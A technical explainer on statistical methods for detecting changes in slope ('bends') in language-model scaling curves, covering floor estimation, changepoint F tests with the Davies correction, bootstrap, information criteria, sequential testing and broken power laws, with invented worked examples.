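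Adding more small-scale runs does not make the floor estimate reliable. In the experiment by Lourie and colleagues where floors varied so widely, each sample contained 128 runs, spread over models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They consider floor estimates unreliable until the curve begins to level off. The choice of floor also decided the conclusion when they compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range. The design that was worse at every measured scale was predicted to eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. Both versions predicted the held-out larger models about equally well, so there was no way to tell from the data which was right.

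### The standard fit and its history

Most researchers fit scaling curves with the procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used. For each run, they take the difference z between the logarithm of the predicted loss and the logarithm of the measured loss. They then choose the constants that minimise the average Huber loss of these differences:

Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

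with δ = 0.001. Small misses count by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size, so one failed run cannot drag the whole curve towards it. On a loss of 2.00, the switch comes at a miss of 0.002 nats. That is smaller than typical seed noise, which means that half or more of ordinary runs fall in the proportional part. The fit therefore behaves much like one that minimises absolute errors. It gives limited weight to any single distant point, including the first run past a genuine bend.

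No formula gives the best constants directly. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until no small change reduces the fitting error, but it can stop there even when very different constants would fit better. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the search from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and kept the best fit.

Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the published Chinchilla curve was a poor fit to the runs it was based on. The advice to grow data roughly in step with model size has held up fairly well, but a developer who used the published floor in the null hypothesis would have tested new runs against the wrong curve.

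In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that readers could rarely check the curve fits. Of these papers, 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Most did not report testing the fitted law in any meaningful way. Among those that gave the number of data points, most had fewer than 50, and some had as few as four.

They also refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs in several ways. Starting the fitting program from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants gave a law almost identical to the published one, although the full grid of starting guesses found a better fit elsewhere. An analyst who starts near the accepted answer may therefore simply get it back. Changing the error measure from Huber loss to squared or absolute error mattered less than many other choices, but still led to a wide range of recommended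 model sizes. When they fitted their own models, leaving out those above about 100 million parameters considerably changed the recommended ratio of data to parameters. Each of these choices changes the no-bend curve that a frontier run is tested against, although none of the experiments was about bends.

### Equally good fits, very different forecasts

Even with a better search, two sets of constants may fit the small runs equally well but give different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) set out to measure how far apart those forecasts can be.

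They took four published ladders: 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3, 149 runs from Apple, and 81 runs from Delphi, an open suite of models. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' five-constant formula to each ladder from 3,125 starting guesses. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well but gave the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 on one ladder and up to 146 on another.

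For comparison, the early bend in the invented example is equivalent to losing a factor of 10 in compute at 10^24 FLOP. So on all four ladders, a developer could find a shortfall that large against one no-bend curve and no shortfall against another that fits the small runs just as well.

Part of this spread comes from poor searches for the best fit. The standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible fit, so many other curves could match them. Denser grids of starting guesses usually narrowed the range of forecasts, though on the Llama 3 runs a search from 32 guesses found a better fit than one from 3,125. But Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extremes with a local search that can miss more extreme fits, so the true ranges for the standard fits are at least as wide as the ones they found.

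Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic ladder to show that the problem persists even when the search for the best fit is nearly perfect. The true curve has no floor, and it bends at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, where its exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33. They drew ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, added 2% noise, and fitted a no-bend power law with a floor. Two of the resulting fits differed in quality by less than 0.12%, but at 3 × 10^23 FLOP they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed for the same loss. The curve was designed to produce such a conflict, so the example doesn't show that conflicts this large are typical.

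Based on the published numbers, all the no-bend fits within 1% of the best one predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The true curve is at about 0.045 there, far below that range, because the fits wrongly represent the shallower slope as the approach to a floor. So a range that covers every good no-bend fit may still exclude the true value if the curve has bent. However, the best fit's score corresponds to an average miss of about 6%, several times what 2% noise would produce. A developer who had measured the noise would have noticed that both of the nearly tied fits were poor.

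The 0.120 to 0.239 range is exact, up to a small tolerance, because Mlodozeniec and Frei computed it with branch and bound, a method that searches the whole space of constants instead of sampling it. For a curve in compute alone, they rewrite the power law as

L = E + K·r^s

where s is the natural logarithm of compute relative to the smallest run, K is the reducible loss at that run, and r = e^(−a). In this form, raising E, K or r can never lower the predicted loss at any run in the ladder. Now take a box of possible constants, with a lowest and highest value for each. The lowest corner gives the smallest loss that any curve in the box can predict for a run, and the highest corner gives the largest. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these unavoidable penalties over all runs gives a limit on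 how good any fit in the box could be.

The program discards a box if even that limit is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tries again, until no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. To find the range of forecasts, it searches the boxes in order of their predicted loss at the target scale and stops at the first one that contains only near-optimal fits.

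With three constants, each end of the range took less than a minute to compute. Computing time grows steeply with the number of constants, and finding the ranges for the five-constant formula at the required precision was infeasible, so the figures of 14 and 146 come from local search. This limitation matters less for bends, because a curve of loss against compute needs only three constants.

The method does not account for seed noise. It gives the range of nearly tied fits for one set of runs, and different seeds would give a different range. A 1% tolerance is also far stricter than a standard 95% interval, which under least squares, with ten points and three constants, would admit fits whose squared error is up to about 80% above the minimum. A developer should therefore treat the certified range as a minimum for the uncertainty.

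### Reporting a bend only if it survives

The developer should test the frontier run against several curves chosen before seeing that run, because someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a curve that makes it look normal or alarming. For language loss over several orders of magnitude in scale, a reasonable set is a power law with a free floor, the same law with the floor fixed at several plausible values, and a quadratic for curvature inside the range. If the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, the set needs both the additive and the coupled formula. It should not include a straight line in raw log loss. A broken power law is the rival explanation, and it should meet a stricter standard because each break adds three constants (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026).

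The developer then fits every curve with the largest runs left out and compares the forecasts with what those runs achieved. *RoboJEPA* does this with 47 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters, scoring each formula on 33 checkpoints from models of 4 and 8 billion. (Checkpoints from one model share its seed and its tuning, so 33 of them carry much less information than 33 separate runs.)

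Held-out forecasts can be very good. Delphi's developers, the Marin project, registered a forecast before training their largest model, at 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page for one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss while using 300 times less compute. On a loss of 2.00, that would be 0.004 nats, well below the late bend's gap. But Delphi is one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that were at least 14-fold apart in compute when extrapolated almost exactly this far. Marin's forecast was right, but the small runs alone did not determine it. This success is good evidence against a large bend before 10^23 FLOP. It is weaker evidence for one formula over another, because in about 2,000 held-out predictions by Ignatov, the usual power law with a floor had a median error of 2.60%, and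 a differently shaped curve with the same number of constants had 2.57%.

The next check is to plot each run's residual, its measured loss minus the fitted loss, against log compute. If the formula is right, the residuals scatter around zero by about as much as repeated seeds do. Stretches of residuals with the same sign, or residuals several times larger than the seed noise, mean that the curve is missing something. This plot would have immediately exposed the poor fit in the synthetic example. It would also expose the early bend if seed noise were 0.003, though probably not if it were 0.008. The cause can't be identified from the pattern alone. Zhao and Ren list a changing slope and a wrong floor as possible explanations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* adds changes in the data mixture and problems with the training method. Refitting without the smallest runs is also useful, because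 models with very little data may barely improve on guessing, and a flat stretch at the left end distorts the slope everywhere else.

The developer should call a result a bend only if the frontier run's loss is above every curve in the set, and above each curve's near-tied fits, by more than the noise allows. This rule makes real bends much harder to detect. In the late-bend example, with one run per decade from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP and seed noise of 0.003, the run at 10^24 would be 4.8 standard errors above the no-bend curve if that curve were known exactly. When the developer has to estimate the floor, slope and level from those four runs, the forecast is uncertain by about 0.006, and the same gap is only 2.2 standard errors. With seed noise of 0.008, it is 0.8 standard errors. In that case the developer should report that the runs fit both a straight curve and a slope that has halved, and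 give the range of losses each predicts at the next scale.

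## Testing for a change in slope

One run above a forecast from four smaller runs is too little evidence to establish a bend. With runs at more scales, a developer can test whether two slopes fit better than one, and whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce.

The ten losses below come from the invented curve with the late bend, where the slope halves at 10^23.6 FLOP. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.010 on the log axis at every scale, so all ten runs get equal weight. At 10^24 FLOP, this equals 0.0046 nats, which is between the two seed-noise figures used earlier. An analyst who sees only the losses starts by assuming a floor of 1.80.

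| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Log10 of (loss − 1.80) | Distance from best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.611 | −0.091 | +0.016 |
| 10^20.5 | 2.456 | −0.183 | −0.005 |
| 10^21 | 2.372 | −0.243 | +0.006 |
| 10^21.5 | 2.291 | −0.309 | +0.010 |
| 10^22 | 2.194 | −0.405 | −0.015 |
| 10^22.5 | 2.135 | −0.475 | −0.014 |
| 10^23 | 2.090 | −0.538 | −0.006 |
| 10^23.5 | 2.032 | −0.635 | −0.033 |
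| 10^24 | 2.016 | −0.666 | +0.007 |
| 10^24.5 | 1.995 | −0.710 | +0.033 |

The squares of the distances in the last column add up to 0.00311. This total is the residual sum of squares (RSS) of the no-bend line, and a bend has to reduce it by more than an extra parameter normally would.

### A changepoint fixed in advance

The simplest test applies when the developer named a possible changepoint before seeing the losses, perhaps because the training data changed there. The two-segment model is

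y = a + b·x + d·max(0, x − c)

where y is the log of reducible loss, x is the log of compute and c is the changepoint. (Here a is the height of the line, not the scaling exponent.) The last term is zero up to c and then grows steadily, so the two lines join at c. Their slopes are b and b + d. If d is zero there is no bend, and a positive d means that loss falls more slowly beyond c.

The F statistic compares the improvement in fit with the error that remains:

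F = (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / (RSS₁/(n − k))

RSS₀ is the residual sum of squares for the straight line, and RSS₁ is the same quantity for the two-segment model. The number of runs is n, and k is the number of constants fitted in the two-segment model, which is three when c is fixed. If there is no bend, F is usually near 1, and with ten runs it exceeds the critical value of 5.59 only 5% of the time, which is the false-positive rate.

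Suppose the developer changed the data mixture at 10^22 FLOP and tests for a bend there. The two-segment fit lowers the RSS to 0.00213, so

F = (0.00311 − 0.00213) / (0.00213/7) = 3.2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. (The p-value is the chance of an F at least this large if there is no bend.) The test misses the real bend, largely because it looks for it more than a decade and a half of compute too early.

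A significant result at a chosen position can also mislead, because it may reflect a change somewhere else, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, a guide for economists. So if the test at 10^22 had been significant, it would have been weak evidence that the data mixture caused the bend.

### Searching for the changepoint

Usually nobody knows where a bend would be. In 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed trying every position and keeping the one with the strongest evidence. Here are the results at six positions on the ten-run ladder.

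| Candidate changepoint (FLOP) | RSS with a bend there | F |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.00278 | 0.8 |
| 10^21.5 | 0.00263 | 1.3 |
| 10^22 | 0.00213 | 3.2 |
| 10^22.5 | 0.00175 | 5.4 |
| 10^23 | 0.00143 | 8.3 |
| 10^23.5 | 0.00063 | 27.4 |

The largest F is 27.4, at 10^23.5 FLOP. The fitted slope is 0.152 before that point and 0.084 after it, close to the true values of 0.150 and 0.075.

The search stops at 10^23.5 because a changepoint at 10^24 would leave only one run beyond it. The second line could then pass exactly through that run, and the test would only show whether the run was high. False alarms also tend to cluster near the ends of a search. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows this in simulations of tests for a jump in an average, and recommends a minimum segment length where the analyst can justify one. Excluding the end of the ladder is awkward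 for a developer, because a new bend would appear there.

Trying every position can be slow on long or complicated datasets. *segmented* (Muggeo, 2008) describes a faster method. It starts from a guess for the changepoint and fits two lines that may have a gap between them at that point. The size of the gap, divided by the change in slope, gives the distance to move the guess. The method repeats this until the gap closes. In data on Down syndrome, it estimated that a mother's risk starts to climb at age 31.1, with a standard error of 0.7 years. But it can stop at a changepoint that is only better than those nearby, so Muggeo suggests trying several starting guesses. A full search is quick enough for a curve with ten training runs.

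Searching for a bend also tends to exaggerate its estimated size, because a test is more likely to detect a change when noise has enlarged it, and the search then selects the position where the change looks largest. In one simulation by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, where the test had about 50% power, detected jumps seemed 62% larger than they were. With four times as much data and power above 97%, the exaggeration was about 7%. A developer who has barely detected a bend should therefore expect the real change in slope to be smaller than the estimate.

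A ladder may also have more than one bend. If the slope changes twice, a search for a single bend may place it between the two, where nothing happened. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual procedure for finding several breaks, which Boldea and Hall explain. The analyst tests for no breaks against at least one, then one against two, and continues until a test detects no further break. Economists usually allow up to five breaks, with at least 15% of the data in each segment. On a ten-run ladder, 15% is one and a half runs, too few to determine a line, so searching for several bends makes sense only on much longer ladders. Bai and Perron's procedure also doesn't require the segments to join. *cpop* (2022) describes a model that suits scaling data better, because it fits a continuous line with several slope changes and allows unevenly spaced points.

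### Why ordinary tables fail

If the position of the bend had been fixed in advance, an F of 27.4 would have a p-value of about 0.001. The correct p-value here is larger because the search covered many positions, which makes it more likely that noise at one of them would look like a bend.

The usual correction for an extra parameter does not solve this. When d is zero, the two-segment model is the same straight line for every value of c, so the changepoint has no true value to estimate. Standard theory assumes that every parameter has one. Statisticians often call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies, who published a workaround in papers in 1977 and 1987.

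Critical values for long data series show how much the search matters. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a 5% critical value of 3.79 for one coefficient that may change at the midpoint, and 8.68 if the change could come anywhere in the middle 70% of the data. (The paper corrects a table from 1993, in which some values were so low that a nominal 5% test gave 8.4% false positives.)

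These critical values do not carry over directly to scaling curves. As Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks*, Andrews assumes that the distribution of the explanatory variables stays the same, and the results change when it does not. Compute breaks this assumption because it only rises along a ladder. The evidence for a change in slope also varies more smoothly from one position to the next than the evidence for a jump, so noise has fewer separate chances to produce a false bend. This lowers the critical value, but ten runs give a poor estimate of the noise, which raises it.

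Davies's method puts an upper limit on the p-value. In the form that Muggeo gives, for a change in either direction, it is

p ≤ 2·[Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)]

The t statistic is the estimated change in slope divided by its standard error, and its square is F. M is the largest absolute value of t across all candidate changepoints, Φ is the normal distribution function, and V is the total amount t rises and falls as the candidate changepoint moves along the axis. The first term is the chance of a false alarm at a single position, and the second accounts for searching across positions. A t statistic that varies more along the axis is more likely to be large somewhere by chance.

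This version needs a large sample or known noise. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the result to noise estimated from the data. Muggeo's program uses a small-sample formula of this kind (in *R/davies.test.r*) for ordinary regressions with up to 300 points. For ten evenly spaced runs and a changepoint anywhere from 10^21 to 10^23.5 FLOP, the 5% critical value from the small-sample bound is about 10.8, nearly twice the ordinary 5.59. This calculation uses the average movement of t when there is no bend, which depends only on the spacing of the runs. If the analyst knew the noise exactly, the critical value would be about 5.8, compared with an ordinary 3.84.

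An analyst who searched for the best bend position but kept the ordinary critical value would report a bend in about 15% of straight ladders, three times the intended rate. Muggeo likewise reports that naive tests give three to five times the intended number of false positives.

The correction raises the p-value for the ten runs from 0.001 to at most 0.006. That is still strong evidence for a bend, provided the floor is 1.80.

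### The bootstrap, with the floor refitted

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the floor as well. To a first approximation, raising the floor adds a term to the straight line that is proportional to 1/(L − E), so the test can let the floor vary by including this term in both models. The RSS of the no-bend fit then falls from 0.00311 to 0.00144. It needs a floor of about 1.89, well above the true value, to get there. A bend at 10^23.5 now reduces the RSS only to 0.00059, with six runs to spare after fitting four constants:

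F = (0.00144 − 0.00059) / (0.00059/6) = 8.6

An ordinary table gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this. Searching for the changepoint matters even more when the floor is free, because t changes more as the candidate changepoint moves. Davies's bound on the p-value is about 0.19, and the 5% critical value may be as high as 19. The approximation is rough for such a large shift in the floor, but an exact refit leads to the same conclusion.

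Simulation handles both the search and the floor without a table or an approximation. In a parametric bootstrap, the analyst creates many artificial ladders that have no bend, analyses each one in the same way as the real ladder, and counts how often the evidence for a bend is at least as strong. The steps are:

1. Fit the no-bend power law to the real runs, including its floor, slope and level. Estimate the noise from the scatter around the fit, or use a figure from repeated runs.
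2. Fit the two-segment model at every candidate changepoint, estimating the floor again each time, and record the largest F.
3. Create an artificial ladder by taking the no-bend curve's loss at each real level of compute and adding random noise. If the noise differs between scales, the artificial noise should differ in the same way.
4. Analyse the artificial ladder exactly as in steps 1 and 2. Refit the floor in both models, search the same positions and record the largest F.
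5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial ladders whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

Estimating the floor once from the real runs and reusing it in step 4 would treat the floor as known, as the first analysis of the ten runs did. Far too many straight ladders would then seem to bend.

*Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) used a related bootstrap to test the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a threshold. In 218 years of American data, the best-fitting kink was at a debt of 44% of GDP, with an F of 5.66. That would have been significant at about the 2% level if Hansen had chosen the position in advance. But the bootstrap p-value was 0.15, so the data did not establish a kink. With 10,000 repetitions, a bootstrap p-value is accurate to within about 0.006.

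Hansen's method builds each artificial dataset by multiplying the residuals by random numbers, so it need not assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap, even where tables of critical values exist, and taking the residuals from the no-bend fit. But with only ten runs, the residuals are a poor guide to the noise. They are smaller than the real errors because the curve was fitted to the same runs, and one odd run can dominate them. With so few runs, drawing the noise from a specified distribution is more reliable, as long as the distribution is reasonable.

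Large-sample tables can also make a test too cautious. In simulations with 100 observations, *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time* (El-Shagi and Giesen, 2010) found that a common test based on the largest statistic gave only about two-thirds of the intended false positives, which reduced its power.

The parametric bootstrap assumes that the no-bend formula is right, that the noise has the chosen size and shape, and that the runs' errors are independent. Loss spikes would violate the second assumption. In Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, noise with frequent extreme values increased false positives, mainly near the ends of the data. The analyst can repeat the bootstrap with a heavier-tailed noise distribution to see whether the p-value changes much.

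Measuring the noise separately helps a great deal. If many repeated runs had shown a standard deviation of 0.010, the analyst could divide the drop in RSS by 0.010² instead of estimating the noise from six spare data points. Even with the floor refitted, Davies's bound would fall from 0.19 to about 0.03. Repeating runs with different seeds may not be enough, because the standard deviation also has to include tuning error and any other scatter between runs.

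### BIC on ten runs

Many analysts compare a straight line and a bent one with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For least-squares fits, the Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

and the model with the lower score wins. A bend with an unknown changepoint adds two parameters, d and c. BIC therefore prefers it when n·ln(RSS₀/RSS₁) exceeds 2·ln n. With ten runs the condition is

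RSS₁/RSS₀ < e^(−0.46) = 0.63

so a 37% drop in squared error is enough. This is weak evidence. Treating the changepoint as an ordinary parameter, a standard F test with two extra parameters and six spare runs would give a p-value of 0.63³, or 0.25. That test ignores the Davies problem, but Davies's bound, which takes account of it, gives a similar figure of about 0.23. BIC would therefore announce a bend in nearly a quarter of straight ten-run ladders even if the analyst knew the floor. With the floor refitted, the naive p-value at BIC's threshold rises to 0.32.

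Muggeo suggests using BIC to choose how many changepoints to include, which is different from testing whether there is one at all. BIC's penalty per parameter grows with the size of the dataset, from 2.3 for ten points to 6.9 for 1,000.

Boldea and Hall describe a stricter version that penalises each changepoint three times as heavily as an ordinary coefficient. With ten runs, it would require a 60% drop in squared error to favour a bend. Its justification rests on large-sample theory, and it is not widely used.

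The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a correction for small samples:

AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here k also counts the noise level as a parameter. With ten runs, the AICc penalty is 10 for the straight line and 25 for the bent one, so the bent line has to reduce the squared error by 78% to get a lower AICc. If the analyst also refits the floor, the required reduction is 91%. Both false positives and detections of moderate bends are then very rare. The analyst can't choose the false-positive rate with any of these criteria.

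BIC also approximates a Bayesian comparison, in which the analyst states how plausible each bend was before seeing the runs. The comparison gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are with a bend than without one. BIC leaves the prior assumptions implicit, even though they matter when there are only ten runs.

In the example, suppose the noise is known to be 0.010, the changepoint is equally likely to be at any of the six positions, and the change in slope has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If other evidence puts the floor at 1.80 with a standard error of 0.03, about as in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the Bayes factor is about 34 in favour of a bend. If the floor is known less precisely, with a standard error of 0.10, the same runs give a Bayes factor of only about 4. Both figures use the same approximation for the floor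 as before. Someone who initially gave a bend a 10% chance would raise that to about 79% in the first case and 29% in the second.

### A verdict on the ten runs

These are the results for the same ten losses, with the corrected p-values taken from Davies's bound.

| Method | Floor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F at the best position, ordinary table | Fixed at 1.80 | p = 0.001 |
| Largest F, corrected for the search | Fixed at 1.80 | p at most 0.006 |
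| F at the best position, ordinary table | Refitted | p = 0.03 |
| Largest F, corrected for the search | Refitted | p at most 0.19 |
| The same, with noise known to be 0.010 | Refitted | p at most 0.03 |
| BIC | Refitted | Bend |
| BIC with the stricter penalty | Refitted | No bend, narrowly |
| Small-sample AIC | Refitted | No bend |

An analyst with only these ten losses should report that they do not establish a bend. Once the floor is refitted and the search is taken into account, a straight ladder might produce evidence this strong nearly a fifth of the time. BIC correctly selects a bend here, but it would also select one for many straight ladders.

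Keeping the no-bend curve is a mistake here because the true slope halved. The report should include the estimated change in slope and its uncertainty as well as the p-value. With the floor refitted and the changepoint held at 10^23.5, the estimated change is 0.084 with a standard error of about 0.029, before allowing for the search for the changepoint. This estimate is compatible with a halved slope. Better knowledge of the floor or the noise could settle whether the curve bends, without another frontier run.

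### Errors that neighbouring runs share

The calculations so far assume that the errors in different runs are independent. In a real ladder, neighbouring runs often share a learning-rate rule, a version of the training data or a change to the code. If the shared choice is slightly bad, several losses in a row will be slightly high, which can look like a change in slope.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give a correction for noise in which each error has a correlation of ρ with the one before and the correlation dies away steadily after that. The threshold for F should be multiplied by about

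(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

which is 1.9 for a correlation of 0.3 and 3 for 0.5. They derived it for jumps in long series, so it is only a rough guide for a ladder. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for the ten runs with a known floor would rise from 10.8 to about 32. The observed F of 27.4 would no longer be significant, even if the analyst were sure of the floor.

Ten residuals are too few to rule out a correlation of this size, because the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.3. The analyst can instead repeat the bootstrap with correlated noise, using a few plausible values of ρ, and report whether the conclusion changes. Noise is especially strongly correlated across checkpoints from a single training run, so the analyst should normally use one point per run.

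It is better to prevent the correlation. If the developer has to change the code or data partway up the ladder, repeating one or two smaller runs with the new version will show whether the change shifted the loss.

### Testing again after every new model

A developer who tests the curve at the 5% level after every new model risks a false alarm each time. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The actual chance is lower because each test adds only one model and reuses the rest of the data, but it keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

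If the developer knows how many tests there will be, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among them, so that each of ten tests is run at 0.5%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. Boldea and Hall recommend the same adjustment when an analyst tests for one break after another, with each test run at 1% if there are up to five. The correction is cautious because it doesn't account for the overlap between tests, and it requires a limit on the number of tests.

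A sequential test lets a developer check for a bend after every model. Before each run, the developer writes down a straight curve and a specific bent one, with the noise expected around each. After the run, the developer divides the probability of the result under the bent curve by its probability under the straight one, then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by that ratio. If the straight curve is right, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many runs follow, so the developer can announce a bend as soon as it does.

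Take the late bend with seed noise of 0.008, and suppose for the moment that both curves are known exactly. At 10^24 FLOP they are 0.014 apart. A run that lands exactly on the bent curve multiplies the total by

e^(0.014²/(2 × 0.008²)) = 4.6

which is not enough for an announcement. At 10^24.5 the gap is 0.028, and another run on the bent curve multiplies the total by more than 400. If the first run had instead landed on the straight curve, the total would have fallen to about 0.2, and later evidence for a bend would have had to make up the difference.

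The guarantee fails if the developer picks the bent curve after seeing the runs. To cover several possible bends, the developer can give each a weight in advance and average their totals using those weights. The no-bend curve is also uncertain, so a safe approach is to compare the bent forecasts with whichever no-bend curve best fits all the runs so far, refitting its floor each time. This preserves the limit on false alarms but delays announcing a real bend, because a slightly higher floor will let the no-bend curve fit the first high losses.

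## Fitting a broken power law

The two-segment model assumes that the slope changes all at once. A real change could take a decade of compute or more, for example if a developer phases in new training data over several runs. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for this, adapted from curves that astrophysicists already used:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

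Here y is the loss or another measure of error, x is the scale, and ∏ multiplies together the terms for all the breaks, numbered i = 1 to n. With no breaks, the product disappears, leaving the usual power law with a floor, which has three constants. Each break adds three more constants: its position, the change in slope and how gradual that change is. The table gives the values of these constants for the invented curve with the early bend at 10^22 FLOP, with x in units of 10^20 FLOP.

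| Constant | What it sets | Early bend |
|---|---|---|
| a | The floor | 1.80 |
| b | The size of the reducible loss | 0.80 |
| c0 | The slope before the first break | 0.15 |
| d1 | The position of the break | 100 |
| c1 | The change in slope at the break | −0.075 |
| f1 | How gradual the change is | Close to 0 |

Far below the break, x/d1 is tiny and the bracket is almost 1, so the break has no effect. Far above it, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible, so the two exponents multiply, f1 cancels, and the bracket becomes (x/d1)^(−c1). The slope there is c0 + c1, or 0.075. A positive c1 would have made the curve steeper.

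Caballero and colleagues call f the sharpness of a break, although a smaller f gives a sharper one. The slope goes from 10% to 90% of its total change over about 1.9·f decades, so a break with f = 0.1 takes a fifth of a decade and one with f = 2 takes nearly four. Natural logarithms show how this relates to the two-segment model. With z = ln x and one break,

ln(y − a) = ln b − c0·z − c1·f1·ln(1 + e^((z − ln d1)/f1))

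As f1 approaches zero, f1·ln(1 + e^((z − ln d1)/f1)) approaches max(0, z − ln d1), the term that bends the line in the two-segment model. A one-break law is therefore the two-segment model with a rounded corner and a floor.

### Finding the constants

Caballero and colleagues fit the formula by trying a coarse grid of values for all the constants, then refining the best combination with a least-squares routine. With ten values per constant, the grid has a million combinations for a one-break law and a billion for a two-break law.

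Both stages minimise the squared difference between ln(y + 1) for the measured and predicted values. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm finite if an error rate reaches zero. This does little harm for language loss, where a miss of 0.01 nats changes ln(y + 1) by 0.0028 at a loss of 2.60 and by 0.0033 at 2.00. All runs therefore get similar weight, which is about right if seed noise is constant in nats. But for small error rates, ln(y + 1) is almost linear in y. Predicting 2% when the true rate is 1% gives a difference of only 0.01, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary logarithm.

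One suggested method for choosing the number of breaks is to hold out the few largest runs available for fitting. The analyst fits laws with zero, one, two or more breaks to the smaller runs and keeps the number that best predicts the held-out runs. If there is a sharp break low on the curve, the analyst can also drop the runs below it, choosing the cut-off that gives the best predictions of the held-out runs.

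This is a reasonable way to choose a forecasting formula but a poor way to look for a new bend. If the slope changed only in the largest runs, the smaller ones contain little or no sign of it, so the procedure may well choose a law without that break. The procedure also has no stated false-positive rate. If there is no bend, c1 is zero and neither d1 nor f1 has a true value, so the Davies problem involves two constants rather than one. An analyst who wants a p-value can use the bootstrap described earlier, fitting the broken law to each artificial ladder instead of two straight lines.

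### A gradual bend can pass for a higher floor

The next table extends the earlier free-floor fit to more gradual versions of the early bend, in which the slope still halves around 10^22 FLOP. The runs are again noiseless, with one at each power of ten from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP.

| f1 | Decades for 10% to 90% of the change | Floor of the no-bend fit | Exponent of the no-bend fit | Largest miss (nats) |
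|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 2.02 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.01 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.97 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

With f1 = 2, the true slope falls from 0.143 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.082 at 10^24, yet a law with no bend fits every run to within 0.001 nats. With seed noise of 0.003, an analyst would need to train each of the five models about 46 times for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they knew the noise and the exact shape of the bend. With f1 = 1, four runs of each model would be enough.

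The two explanations lead to different forecasts, but the gap between them grows slowly with compute. For f1 = 2, the no-bend fit overestimates the loss at 10^25 FLOP, predicting 2.048 when the true value is 2.040. At 10^26 FLOP, it predicts 2.021 when the true value is 2.001.

*RoboJEPA* has an example of this trade-off. On recordings from a real robot arm, an ordinary power law fitted to the smaller models had a floor of 0.182 and a constant slope of 0.151. The second-order law had a floor of 0.218, and its fitted constants imply a slope that steepens from about 0.22 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.43 at 10^22. On simulated kitchen scenes, the floor was 0.075 under the ordinary law and 0.171 under the second-order law. A broken power law with one break gave nearly the same floors as the second-order law. Whether progress above the floor was steady or speeding up therefore depended on which floor the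 analyst accepted. Both curved laws predicted the larger models better than the ordinary law did, which supports the higher floor.

A broken law also worsens the problem of near-tied fits, because a one-break law has six constants and Mlodozeniec and Frei's exhaustive search was already infeasible with five.

### Four-digit addition and the limit on foresight

Caballero and colleagues also asked how far ahead their formula could predict a break. They trained a small, single-layer transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Arithmetic is one of the tasks where researchers have described sudden, "emergent" improvement. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so they could average results over more than 1,000 random seeds for each training-set size.

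The curve switched to a much steeper power law at about 415 training examples. The fitted formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the number at the break.

To see how much of this was due to noise, they treated the fitted law as the truth and generated exact points from it, as if they had averaged infinitely many seeds. The fit still needed points from training sets of at least 415 examples, the size at which the break occurs, compared with 720 with noise.

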